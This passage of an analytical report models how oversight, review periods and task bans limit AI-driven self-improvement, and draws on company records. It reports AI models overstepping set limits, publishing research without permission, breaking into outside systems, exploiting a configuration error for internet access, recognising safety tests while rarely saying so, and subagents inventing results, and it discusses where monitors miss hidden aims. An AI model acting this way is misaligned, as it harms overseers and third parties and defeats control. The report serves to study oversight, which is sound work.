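Acceleration stops somewhere between the case where a fixed percentage of AI labour is usable and the case where a fixed number of reviewers limits it. If r is 1.39, usable labour has to grow by at least 65% each time software doubles to keep software growth from slowing. Unrestricted labour would double, so the usable share can fall by up to about 18% with each doubling of software. If a company's usable share started at 80% and fell by 18% with each doubling, it would be about 14% after nine doublings, and the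 company's software would still be growing at a constant percentage rate.

The margin depends heavily on r. The usable share could fall by 28% per doubling with Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models, 1.89, but by only about 4% with Tadepalli's estimate for efficiency, 1.07. In Tadepalli's model, a policy that lowered the efficiency returns by about 6% from his baseline would be enough to rule out a software-driven explosion. Oversight that became slightly more burdensome with each generation could have that effect unintentionally.

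Oversight plays a similar role in Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which models the self-improvement loop with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for disease spread. Above 1, a small improvement in one generation of AI leads to a larger one in the next, while below 1 its effects die out. The number depends partly on what Burtsev calls operational closure, the fraction of each potential gain that survives development and reaches the successor. Human review and secure ways of running AI-written code can both reduce that fraction as the volume of work rises.

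In Burtsev's model, more researchers or chips speed up progress without changing whether it is self-amplifying, but lower closure can end the amplification. This is consistent with the result that oversight that takes a fixed share of AI labour leaves r unchanged, because closure applies to each new gain, whereas the usable share applies to the whole workforce. If oversight always takes half of the AI labour, usable labour still doubles when software doubles. With closure at 50%, it grows by only about 41%. If r is 1.39, amplification ends when closure falls below about 72%, which is equivalent to the usable share falling by more than about 18% per doubling.

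Burtsev also shows that, if there are no delays between companies, the loop can sustain itself across an industry even when it can't within any single company. Improvements spread through published research, shared software and staff who change jobs. Suppose two similar companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's. Together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. So a company whose oversight is strict enough to stop its own loop from amplifying may still be part of a larger loop that amplifies.

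### Tasks that stay closed to AI

Some restrictions forbid a kind of work altogether. A company might not let an untrusted model edit the code that trains the model's successor or change the company's security systems. Cunningham and colleagues note that even if AI can do research as well and as cheaply as people, people may still do some of it because of regulation or slow adoption.

Tadepalli's model, in which research needs every task done, allows a rough estimate of the effect. If AI can work on a share α of the tasks, total research output can never exceed

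L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where L is what the human staff could produce alone. The exponent contains σ, which measures how easily extra work on some tasks makes up for less work on others. His baseline value is 0.61.

The table gives research output as a multiple of L for different amounts of AI labour, using his baseline and his formula for dividing labour between tasks.

| Share of tasks open to AI | AI labour 10 times the staff's | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
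|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 68 | 210 | 370 |
| 99% | 11 | 100 | 960 | 130,000 |

When AI labour is plentiful, closing tasks to AI reduces output much more than monitoring does. Suppose the company has 90% of tasks open and AI labour worth 1,000 times its staff. If monitoring used up half of that labour, output would fall from about 210 times the staff's to about 160. If the company instead closed another tenth of the tasks, output would fall to about 52. Control methods that make it safe to open the last tasks therefore add more to research than methods that reduce the labour needed for monitoring.

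When AI labour is scarce, losing some of it to oversight matters more than keeping some tasks off limits. With ten times the staff's labour and 90% of tasks open, there is just enough AI labour to do the open tasks, so opening more adds almost nothing. Losing half of the AI labour would cut output from 11 to 6. A company early in automation should therefore care more about how much labour is lost to oversight than about which tasks remain off limits. The priority reverses once it has millions of AI researchers.

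The exact limits are very uncertain. Tadepalli considers values of σ from 0 to 0.83. With 90% of tasks open, the limit would be 10 times the staff's output if σ is 0 and about 760,000 times if σ is 0.83. But any value below 1 gives some limit, which is enough to stop the loop from sustaining itself. Once research output nears its limit, further gains in software hardly raise it, while new ideas keep getting harder to find.

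Even so, a loop that can't sustain itself could improve software a lot before it slows down. Suppose λ and β are both 1, the staff alone would need 4.5 months to double the software level, and the company has practically unlimited AI labour from the start. With 90% of tasks open to AI, research runs 370 times as fast as the staff could manage alone. Software then gains a constant amount each month, so its percentage growth rate falls steadily. After about four and a half months, the growth rate has fallen to the rate at which the staff alone would have started, but software is 370 times better. That is about eight and a half doublings, nearly as many as in Chan and colleagues' 17 months.

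No company would get unlimited labour all at once, and duplicated work would reduce the gain. With λ at 0.5, growth would return to its starting rate after a little over four doublings. Still, a permanent ban on a tenth of the work wouldn't guarantee a long gap between human-level AI researchers and superhuman systems.

A ban that the company relaxes as its safeguards improve may not prevent self-sustaining acceleration. In Tadepalli's model, on this side of the condition, acceleration sustains itself if the share of tasks reserved for people shrinks by about 24% with each doubling of cumulative research effort. Starting from half of all tasks, the reserved share would be about 10% after six doublings. Chan and colleagues cite a similar finding by Davidson and colleagues, whose model also includes hardware. In that model, fast enough automation could in principle trigger an explosion even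 though some tasks always remain to be automated.

This changes the comparison with a company that uses only trusted models. If a model has to be weak to count as trusted, it can become cheaper to run but can't take on much harder tasks. The share of research it can do would then stop rising, which would cap the company's output as if it had banned AI from the rest. Control could remove that cap by letting stronger models do the harder tasks. It would then do more than make the same progress happen sooner, because it could allow self-improvement to sustain itself when it would otherwise fade.

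How much oversight slows research depends largely on which tasks the company reserves for people. Tadepalli measures a task's share of the work by the hours it takes a human. Approving a training run might take an hour, while writing the code for it takes weeks. If people kept only such approvals, and these made up 1% of the hours, the limit on the speedup would be too high to matter much. Choosing research directions also takes relatively few hours, but a poor choice can waste months of everyone else's work. The hours a task takes are therefore a poor guide to how much the company loses by keeping it from AI.

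### Review periods as a speed limit

Human approval may take little work but a lot of calendar time, and adding AI researchers doesn't shorten the wait. *Comprehension Audits* cites a 2024 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, that no AI system should be able to improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Taken literally, this would require a person to take part in every round of self-improvement.

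The usual growth equation can't represent such a wait because it treats improvement as continuous, with every gain taking effect as soon as it is found. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) instead models improvement as a series of separate cycles. Each cycle raises the software level by some amount and takes some length of time, called the generation time. He then asks under what conditions software could reach infinity by a fixed date, as the continuous equation implies it will whenever r stays above 1.

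He proves that this requires the generation time to shrink towards zero quickly enough. If the first loop took six months and each later loop took half as long as the one before, infinitely many loops would fit into a year, and even a small gain from each could add up without limit. But if no loop can take less than a week, at most 52 fit into a year, so software stays finite no matter how large each gain is.

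A mandatory review sets a minimum time for each loop of self-improvement. If each loop doubles the software level, software improves 4,096-fold in a year when a loop takes one month, and 16-fold when it takes three.

That comparison assumes that a three-month loop achieves no more than a one-month loop, which would be true if research stopped during the review. But the AI models might keep doing research while they wait. If three months of work added three times as much as one month's, each new system would be four times as good as the last, and software would improve 256-fold in a year. The company would lose only the benefit of having better AI researchers sooner. How much a review slows progress therefore depends on what the models are allowed to do during the review.

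A review of fixed length also slows research proportionally more as the loop gets faster. If each doubling in Chan and colleagues' timetable had to wait for a one-month review, and research stopped during that month, the first doubling would take 5.5 months instead of 4.5, and the ninth would take about 1.5 months instead of 0.5. All nine would take about 26 months instead of 17.

A company that lost about a quarter of its AI labour to oversight would also need about 26 months, but its progress would keep accelerating. The company with monthly reviews could never double its software more than once a month. Today, when large training runs can take months, a review might add little to the total time, especially if the company can prepare the next run during it. Reviews would become the main constraint if developers could produce improved systems every week.

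Using only older models has a similar effect. Ord considers an equation in which progress depends on how good AI was a fixed time ago, and finds that AI's abilities can't become infinite in a finite time in this case either. The equation would apply to a company that always waited six months before using a model for research. If control let the company use new models immediately, the six-month delay would disappear, though training time and other delays would remain.

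A minimum generation time limits how many loops fit into a year, but growth can still be faster than exponential if each loop improves software by a larger factor than the last. For example, four successive three-month loops that improved software 2-fold, 4-fold, 8-fold and 16-fold would improve it 1,024-fold in a year. Ord finds it plausible that each loop instead brings the same percentage gain. Progress would then accelerate while AI was shortening the loops, become fast but steady exponential growth once they couldn't get any shorter, and eventually level off.

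Burtsev finds a related limit on how fast the effect of one small improvement can grow. Each trip round the loop multiplies that effect by at most the reproduction number, however much research effort a company adds. With a reproduction number of 1.39, the effect would grow at most 3.7-fold in a year of three-month loops and at most 52-fold in a year of one-month loops. In his model, then, shortening the loop can raise the limit on yearly growth, but adding AI labour can't.

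A rule would have to limit both the size of the gains and the time between them to limit the pace reliably. Ord mentions limits on how much capability may increase per month, as well as enforced pauses at certain capability levels. Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider limits on capability gains within a given period. A rule allowing one doubling every three months would hold progress to 16-fold a year regardless of the number of AI researchers, and nine doublings would take at least 27 months. Such a rule would be hard to enforce without an agreed measure of capability. Ord points out that the same progress can look exponential on one reasonable scale and linear on another.

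Ruling out infinite growth achieves little, since nobody expects it to happen. Ord notes that just running today's process ten times faster would give a decade of progress every year. A one-month minimum generation time would still permit nine doublings in nine months. If that were enough to produce superhuman systems, they would arrive in under a year even with a human decision before every step. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, which would at least show how close they were to such a pace.

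### When chips are scarcer than labour

All of these calculations, like the models they are based on, leave out the computing power needed for experiments. If that computing power is the main constraint, the amount of AI labour matters less, and so does the share of it that oversight takes.

Suppose again that labour contributes only a third of the total effect on progress. With λ at 1.40, losing half of the AI labour would then slow progress by about 28%, compared with 62% when labour is the only input. Control would therefore slow progress less relative to unrestricted use. It would also have a smaller advantage over using trusted models one doubling behind, at about 1.4 times their speed instead of 2.6 times, before accounting for the slowdown from oversight.

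Monitoring can make the compute shortage worse if it runs on chips that the company would otherwise use for experiments. The company could use fewer chips for monitoring by having people do more of the checking, but the speed of research would then again be limited by how much they can read.

The calculations also measure only how much labour the company has, which may be the wrong measure when experiments are scarce. A stronger model might be valuable mainly because it chooses better experiments or learns more from each result. Cunningham and colleagues list a lack of research "taste" among the reasons human labour could remain a bottleneck. If an untrusted model had better taste than the company's staff, keeping it away from decisions about what to test could slow research more than losing half its working time.

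## Experiments on what limits models as AI researchers

The models that outside researchers have tested so far do not have better research taste than human experts. They write and run experiments well, but they choose poor ones and stick with approaches that have failed. Control can't help a model do work beyond its ability, so how much it could add today depends on why companies don't get more research out of their models. The companies may distrust the models, the models may lack the ability, or people may be unable to check the work fast enough.

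An experiment could separate these explanations by giving the same model to similar research teams and varying only how closely each team had to supervise it. None of the studies discussed here did this. They instead looked at agents that worked with few restrictions, people who worked with and without AI, and a company whose reviewers had to handle a large volume of new code.

### Research without a fixed target

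*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models take on and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when the data going into a model for tables has changed in character. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, credits for running experiments, full access to a virtual machine, and access to the open web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

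They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering themselves. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of the 11 collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed in advance had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

The agents failed at deciding what to do. Their first hypotheses resembled the ones the human authors had started with, but the agents dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent had set aside 42 hours for exploration and settled on a method after five. Both agents could have a copy of the model review their drafts, and in about fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again, and finished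 with more than half of their model budget unused.

The agents worked with hardly any restrictions, so distrust can't explain these failures, and even perfect safeguards would have added nothing to this kind of research. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, they saw nearly all of the same problems, so the choice of model or software probably didn't cause them.

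Two papers are a very small sample, though, and the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions. Some of the core team are known for thinking that runaway self-improvement is unlikely any time soon, and they disclose this as a possible bias. Newer models may do better. The experiment may also test the wrong skill, since Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much progress at leading companies depends on open-ended research rather than on steadily improving a measured score.

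Agents do much better when there is a score to improve. Kirgis and colleagues cite several experiments in which agents beat human experts, including one on speeding up the training of a small language model. An agent can try many variations on such a task and keep whichever scores best, without judging whether the question was worth asking. If AI progress can come mostly from work of this kind, agents' lack of taste is less of an obstacle, and distrust of them could matter more. Progress might then accelerate only in narrow abilities, a possibility Cunningham and colleagues discuss.

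Kirgis and colleagues also searched the agents' records for deliberate cheating and found no significant instances. In five cases, a subordinate agent invented or misrepresented results. The main agent, which had instructions to double-check such work, caught all five.

### How much faster people work with AI

People still direct most AI research, so the value of a model depends on how much it speeds them up. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on 246 tasks from their own projects. Fortune reported that they could use AI tools on half of the tasks, and that most chose the code editor Cursor Pro or Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer), but the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

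Other trials of early tools found gains. *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (2026) cites three randomised field experiments by Cui and colleagues with 4,867 professional developers. Those with access to an AI assistant completed about 26% more tasks, and less experienced developers gained more. The developers METR studied knew their projects well, so an assistant had less to add.

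In August 2025 METR (2026) began a second trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers who had also taken part in the first trial finished tasks 18% faster with AI, and new recruits finished them 4% faster. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup, because many developers who gained most from AI no longer wanted to work without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

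Without a clean experiment, METR has turned to weaker evidence. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers estimated that AI raised the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025 and twofold in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers in the first trial had been. METR (2026) also used a language model to estimate how long seven of its staff would have needed for the tasks in 5,305 transcripts of work with Claude Code, a coding agent. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. These estimates cover only tasks that the staff chose to do with AI, including some they might never have done by hand.

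For AI companies specifically, Kwa (2026), in a METR note whose conclusions some colleagues dispute, tried to work out researchers' gains from the amount of code they produce. Anthropic reports that each contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa's simplest model is

U = M^β

where U is the gain in a researcher's output, M is the growth in code and β is the share of time that researchers used to spend coding. If β is a half and AI helps with nothing but code, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and with an allowance for this Kwa settles on about 2.5. If AI also needs 1.83 times as many lines for the same job, a very uncertain figure from METR's first trial, the gain falls to around 2.

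Research also needs chips, so Kwa cites a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of research is proportional to researchers' output raised to the power of 0.55. Under this formula, a 2.8-fold gain in output makes research about 1.77 times as fast.

These formulas also give a rough estimate of how much distrust could slow research. In the last quarter of 2025, before Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview, code output was 2.5 times its old level, which corresponds to research at about 1.29 times its old pace. If Anthropic had refused to use any newer model, research would have stayed at that pace instead of reaching 1.77 times the old one. Safeguards that made the newer models fully usable, with no overhead, would then have sped up research by nearly 40%. This estimate is original to this reference and is probably too high, since it credits newer models with the whole increase in code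 output, some of which must have come from staff getting used to the tools.

A company that stopped using its newest models today would therefore lose something, mostly in engineering, but far less than the several-fold difference that the growth models give for a company with fully automated research.

### The cost of checking

Even a company that fully trusted its models' intentions would have to check their work. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark that uses automated tests to decide whether a model has solved real problems from open-source software projects. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written solutions, most of which had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each solution.

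The reviewers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed. This figure is adjusted for the reviewers' strictness, since they accepted only 68% of the human-written solutions that the projects had adopted. Some of the rejected code was merely untidy, but some broke other parts of the software or didn't solve the problem. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR does not claim to have found a basic limit on ability, because each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would usually revise the work after a review. But human feedback takes up reviewers' time.

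He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied how company-wide adoption of AI affects code review. They followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a one-year goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer merged. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect.

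The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. To separate the effect of AI from changes that affected everyone, He and colleagues compared each developer's output with their own earlier output and with that of other developers at the company in the same month. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold gain. Output rose only about 12% when a developer first used AI, and most of the gain came with continued use. The estimated gain from adopting AI was 44% in newer parts of the codebase and 12% in parts from before 2022, where it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The developers chose when to adopt AI, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The company also placed no limit on spending on AI tools, so the result is closer to an upper bound than a typical case.

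The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which human reviewers wrote comments fell from 39% to 21%.

If the company had still required written comments on 39% of pull requests, and its reviewers had commented on no more than they actually did, the total could have grown only about 1.7-fold, keeping about a third of the actual increase. This is a rough estimate from He and colleagues' figures, and reviewers might have worked harder under such a rule. Still, requiring the old depth of human review could have held this company back more than the heaviest fixed oversight burden in the earlier calculations, which took half of the AI labour.

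The lighter review did no obvious harm. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures miss slow-growing problems, as He and colleagues acknowledge. They are much less reassuring about a model that might have hidden aims, since nobody would reverse a harmful change they hadn't noticed. A company that wanted to guard against deliberate sabotage might need the careful review that this company gave up, or a substitute for it.

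The study can't isolate how much careful review slows work down, because the models, the amount of AI use and the review process all changed over the same months. It does show that review comes under strain when output grows quickly. AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer than others to get from first human review to merging, even after He and colleagues adjusted for the size of the pull requests.

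Reviewing may get harder as people become less familiar with the code. *Training for sustainable scientific software* describes an experiment by Martin-Lopez and colleagues in which 69 students, researchers and professional developers worked both with and without AI. With AI, they completed more than twice as much of a typical task, but their median score on technical questions about the resulting code fell from 100% to 87.5%. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that people now write fewer review comments per line of code in leading open-source AI projects, and far fewer on code from automated accounts.

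AI reviewers could take over some of the reviewing. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, they raised many of the same objections as the human experts, though they mixed the most damaging ones with minor complaints. Both papers were bad, so the experiment couldn't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one, which matters because a reviewer that rejects everything saves people no work.

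### Safety tasks and capability tasks

Checking takes the least effort when a program can score the result. In PostTrainBench, a benchmark by Rank and colleagues (2026), an agent has a fixed amount of time to improve a small language model that has finished its main training. The score depends on how well the improved model answers test questions. The task is a small version of ordinary capability research.

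Wen and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic set up a safety problem in a similar way. Their agents looked for better ways to train a strong model with a weaker model supervising it, a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. Kirgis and colleagues class both projects as tasks with automatic scoring and report that Wen and colleagues' agents outperformed human researchers in a limited comparison.

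A safety problem can therefore be as easy to score as a capability problem, but this one is easy because success means that the strong model performs better, which is close to what PostTrainBench measures. A high score doesn't show whether the strong model is honest. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* argues that most properties safety researchers care about, such as honesty and a willingness to accept correction, are hard to define and harder to score. A model can also behave well in a safety test because it recognises the test, whereas it can't fake the answer to a maths problem it can't solve. The paper cites measurements of a Mythos model's internal activity, which indicated that the model recognised tests in 29% of transcripts, although it said so in only about 1%.

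Scores for capability research have faults too. Half of the code that passed SWE-bench's tests wasn't good enough to use, and a model that improves on a benchmark may not have improved at anything else. But a capability researcher can usually find out whether a model has improved by trying it on real work, while a safety researcher may have no comparable way to find out that a model only appears honest.

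An agent's success at a research task may depend more on whether the task has a clear score than on whether it is about safety. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, the question about controlling personas was closer to safety research than the one about tables, and the agents failed at both. Two cases can't settle this, but they suggest that agents would also struggle with capability research that had no clear score.

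If so, extra AI labour will go mainly to work with clear scores, and capability research has more such work than safety research. A company that makes an untrusted model usable would then speed up capability research more, even if it favoured neither field when dividing the labour, because less of the safety labour would produce anything useful. Safety researchers could reduce the imbalance by turning more of their problems into scored tasks. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, already has a few benchmarks. The company could also give its engineering work to AI and move the engineers to the open-ended safety questions that agents still answer badly.

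## What company records show about restricted and restored use

Anthropic and OpenAI already use their newest models for much of their AI research, although nobody has shown that those models have no hidden aims. Both companies monitor the models while they work. A company that shelves its best model and relies on its staff is therefore the least realistic of the three baselines in the earlier calculations. But in 2026 both companies stopped some of their work after incidents, and OpenAI added safeguards before resuming. Control may matter more for how long companies have to stop using untrusted models when something goes wrong than for whether they use them.

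### How much of the research models do

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The figure counts only lines that reach production. Anthropic's leaders have publicly given estimates of 90% or more, which include scripts and experimental code.

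A model can write most of the code without doing most of the research. In September, Anthropic published a broader measure of AI's role, using a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI takes no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the earlier figure as 1% in March. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

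Anthropic worked out these shares from Slack messages and other internal documents. OpenAI measures how long its agents run. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents ran for fewer total hours than staff worked before June. By mid-August, the research organisation got 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of model output a day at customer prices, and the heaviest-using tenth used more than $7,000.

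A day of an agent's work is not equivalent to a day of a researcher's, though. Over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI set, defined and measured this goal itself, so the announcement is hard to compare with anything at another company.

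Google's statement, which Chan and colleagues quote, describes the use of AI in almost all coding, technical design and research ideation, "to different degrees depending on the task", but gives no numbers. Chan and colleagues call the companies' voluntary reporting incomplete and uneven. It would help if companies reported the common measures that *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes and the share of technical advances that AI produces, which Cunningham and colleagues ask them for.

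None of these figures measures how much faster research has become. The fourfold productivity gain comes from a March 2026 poll in which 130 Anthropic staff compared their output using Claude Mythos Preview with what they thought they would have produced without any AI. Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026) thought an earlier survey, which Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report, provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how Anthropic framed it. METR also criticised the report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

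People also disagree about how much a given productivity gain speeds up overall progress. Anthropic has estimated that doubling the pace would take a gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean a gain of about fortyfold and disputes it. The post guesses that progress would double if AI made the research staff work about five times as fast. On that view, a true fourfold gain would already have made AI progress much faster, which is one reason the post doubts that the gain was fourfold. The value of access to the newest models is therefore uncertain too. Losing them for a month would barely delay progress if Anthropic is right, but could delay it by close to half a month if Redwood Research is right and the fourfold gain is real.

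The gap in research judgement that Kirgis and colleagues found in their experiment may be closing. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared the answers with the researcher's choice. Anthropic's best model in November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. The test favours the models, since Anthropic picked moments where the person had done badly. In 127 other moments where the person had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. So people still have an advantage in choosing research directions, and a company that kept its models out of those decisions would lose less than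 one that kept them away from code.

### What monitoring costs at Anthropic

About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. An automatic monitor screens every action before an agent carries it out, usually within seconds. The agents made more than a billion decisions that month, and the monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in total.

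A second system looks for problems after the fact, including ones that develop gradually across several agents. Mint reports that the system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, and that about 50 of the most serious cases reach a person. Ten people could handle those cases even if each took a full working day. Anthropic's human reviewers currently see so little of the work that they hardly restrict it, unlike the 1,000 reviewers in the earlier example, who limit a company to 10,000 AI researchers.

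The amount of computing power used for monitoring is harder to determine. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety. For research done by AI itself, the share was about 12%. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes this as safety monitoring, while The Business Times describes it as safety work, which would include research. If monitoring is part of the 6%, it used at most 6% of research computing power, far less than the fifth or the half assumed in the earlier calculations.

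So the share of AI labour lost to monitoring may be small, if Anthropic's monitoring is good enough. The low rate of blocked actions doesn't show that it is, because the rate would be low whether the agents behaved well or the monitor missed most of what they did wrong.

Checking the finished work takes more human time. Anthropic says that human code review became a bottleneck as Claude wrote more code, as also happened at the company that He and colleagues studied. A Claude reviewer now reads each proposed change before it can be merged. After testing this reviewer on past changes, Anthropic estimated that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its public website. This helps with ordinary mistakes, but a deliberately hidden flaw would presumably be harder to find than an accidental one.

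### The model that OpenAI withdrew and restored

The closest thing to a direct test of the claim took place at OpenAI in the first half of 2026. OpenAI gave some staff monitored access to a model that could work on its own for very long periods. The model repeatedly acted outside the limits OpenAI had set, in ways that the company's existing tests had not covered. OpenAI withdrew it from internal use, strengthened its safeguards and later gave some staff access again. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes what happened.

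This was a valuable model to lose. In May OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. The model could also do AI research. In a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, it found a better way to lower the learning rate towards the end of training. The learning rate sets how much a model changes at each step. The model published this result outside the company without permission. Other contestants saw it before OpenAI took it down, and six later record-breaking entries cite it, including one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Burtsev's point that improvements spread between companies therefore applies even to research that a company didn't mean to publish.

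OpenAI made four changes before it restored access. It built new tests from the incidents and trained the model further, after finding that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long tasks. It added a monitor that checks the whole session instead of each action separately and can pause the session until the user reviews it. It also made it easier for users to see what the model had done.

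OpenAI then recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than had been caught before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It therefore restored limited access, several weeks before the post appeared, and had seen no successful serious attempts to get around the safeguards since then. The first version of the monitor was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since been adjusting it to interrupt people less often.

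This sequence fits the claim that control makes untrusted models usable. OpenAI was unwilling to use a capable model, improved its oversight, and then started using the model again. The model was still untrusted in the sense used here, because OpenAI had reduced and contained its misbehaviour but had not ruled out hidden aims.

But the case can't show how much control contributed to the model's return to use, because OpenAI also retrained the model in the same period as it improved the monitoring, and retraining counts as alignment rather than control. The retrained model might have been acceptable with the old monitoring, or the original model with the new monitoring. Comparing all four combinations could have separated the two effects, but OpenAI doesn't report such a test.

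The post also omits the numbers needed to estimate speed from this case. It doesn't give the date of the withdrawal, how long it lasted, or the number of users before or after. It also leaves out how often the new monitor catches unwanted actions, how often it interrupts harmless work, and what the researchers used in the meantime. If OpenAI withdrew the model after announcing the mathematical result, and "several weeks" means at least three, the dates in the post imply that the halt lasted no more than about six weeks. It could have been longer if the withdrawal came before the announcement.

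OpenAI had also used the model before adding these safeguards. It gave staff access without waiting for proof that the model was safe, and found the problems by watching what happened. The company presents this as a strength of its approach, because tests before deployment can't anticipate everything. This matters for the speed of AI research because the model was probably out of use for weeks, rather than for as long as establishing trust would take.

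### The halts from July to October

On the day that post appeared, OpenAI shut down the system that runs its training environments after discovering that agents in an evaluation had compromised its research infrastructure. The same agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI soon brought the system back with many more restrictions. It also paused, for two weeks, reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from whether it succeeds.

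OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra* adds that the company kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic also paused work in its higher-risk training environments for several weeks that summer and halted outside cybersecurity evaluations, according to its 31 August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The pause covered the training and evaluation of its most capable models, and UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access* indicates that it also covered their internal use. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October and that OpenAI announced this on 23 October. The Press Trust of India reported at the time that the incident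 happened on 20 September. UA.News dates it to 2 September, but the later date fits better with OpenAI announcing the pause around the 25th. If the later date is right, the pause lasted less than two weeks.

| Halt | What stopped | How long | What changed before work resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, first half of 2026 | Internal use of one long-horizon model | Undisclosed | New tests, further training, monitoring of whole sessions |
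| OpenAI, July and August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks | More secure training environments, wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, to 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Start of the hold undisclosed | Stronger controls on training |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | – |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and internal use of the most capable models | Probably under two weeks | No internet access during training, repairs to flaws found in testing |

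Reuters also reported in September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its flagship model. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within the scope its users had authorised. A company's own researchers may still use a model that it withholds from the public, so the decision would slow the feedback loop only if they lost access too.

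OpenAI published unusually detailed figures on how it allocated computing power during the August restrictions. On 7 August it found preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, might have dangerous cybersecurity abilities, and required all work with the model to move to more secure environments. Over the next week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

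These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing power in the figures, and that the total fell by only about 2%, though OpenAI doesn't state either number. OpenAI also had anecdotal reports from researchers who had found other uses for the computing power. The figures cover a single week and describe training, so they don't show how much research the staff got done. They do suggest that a company with a restricted model continues its work with its other models.

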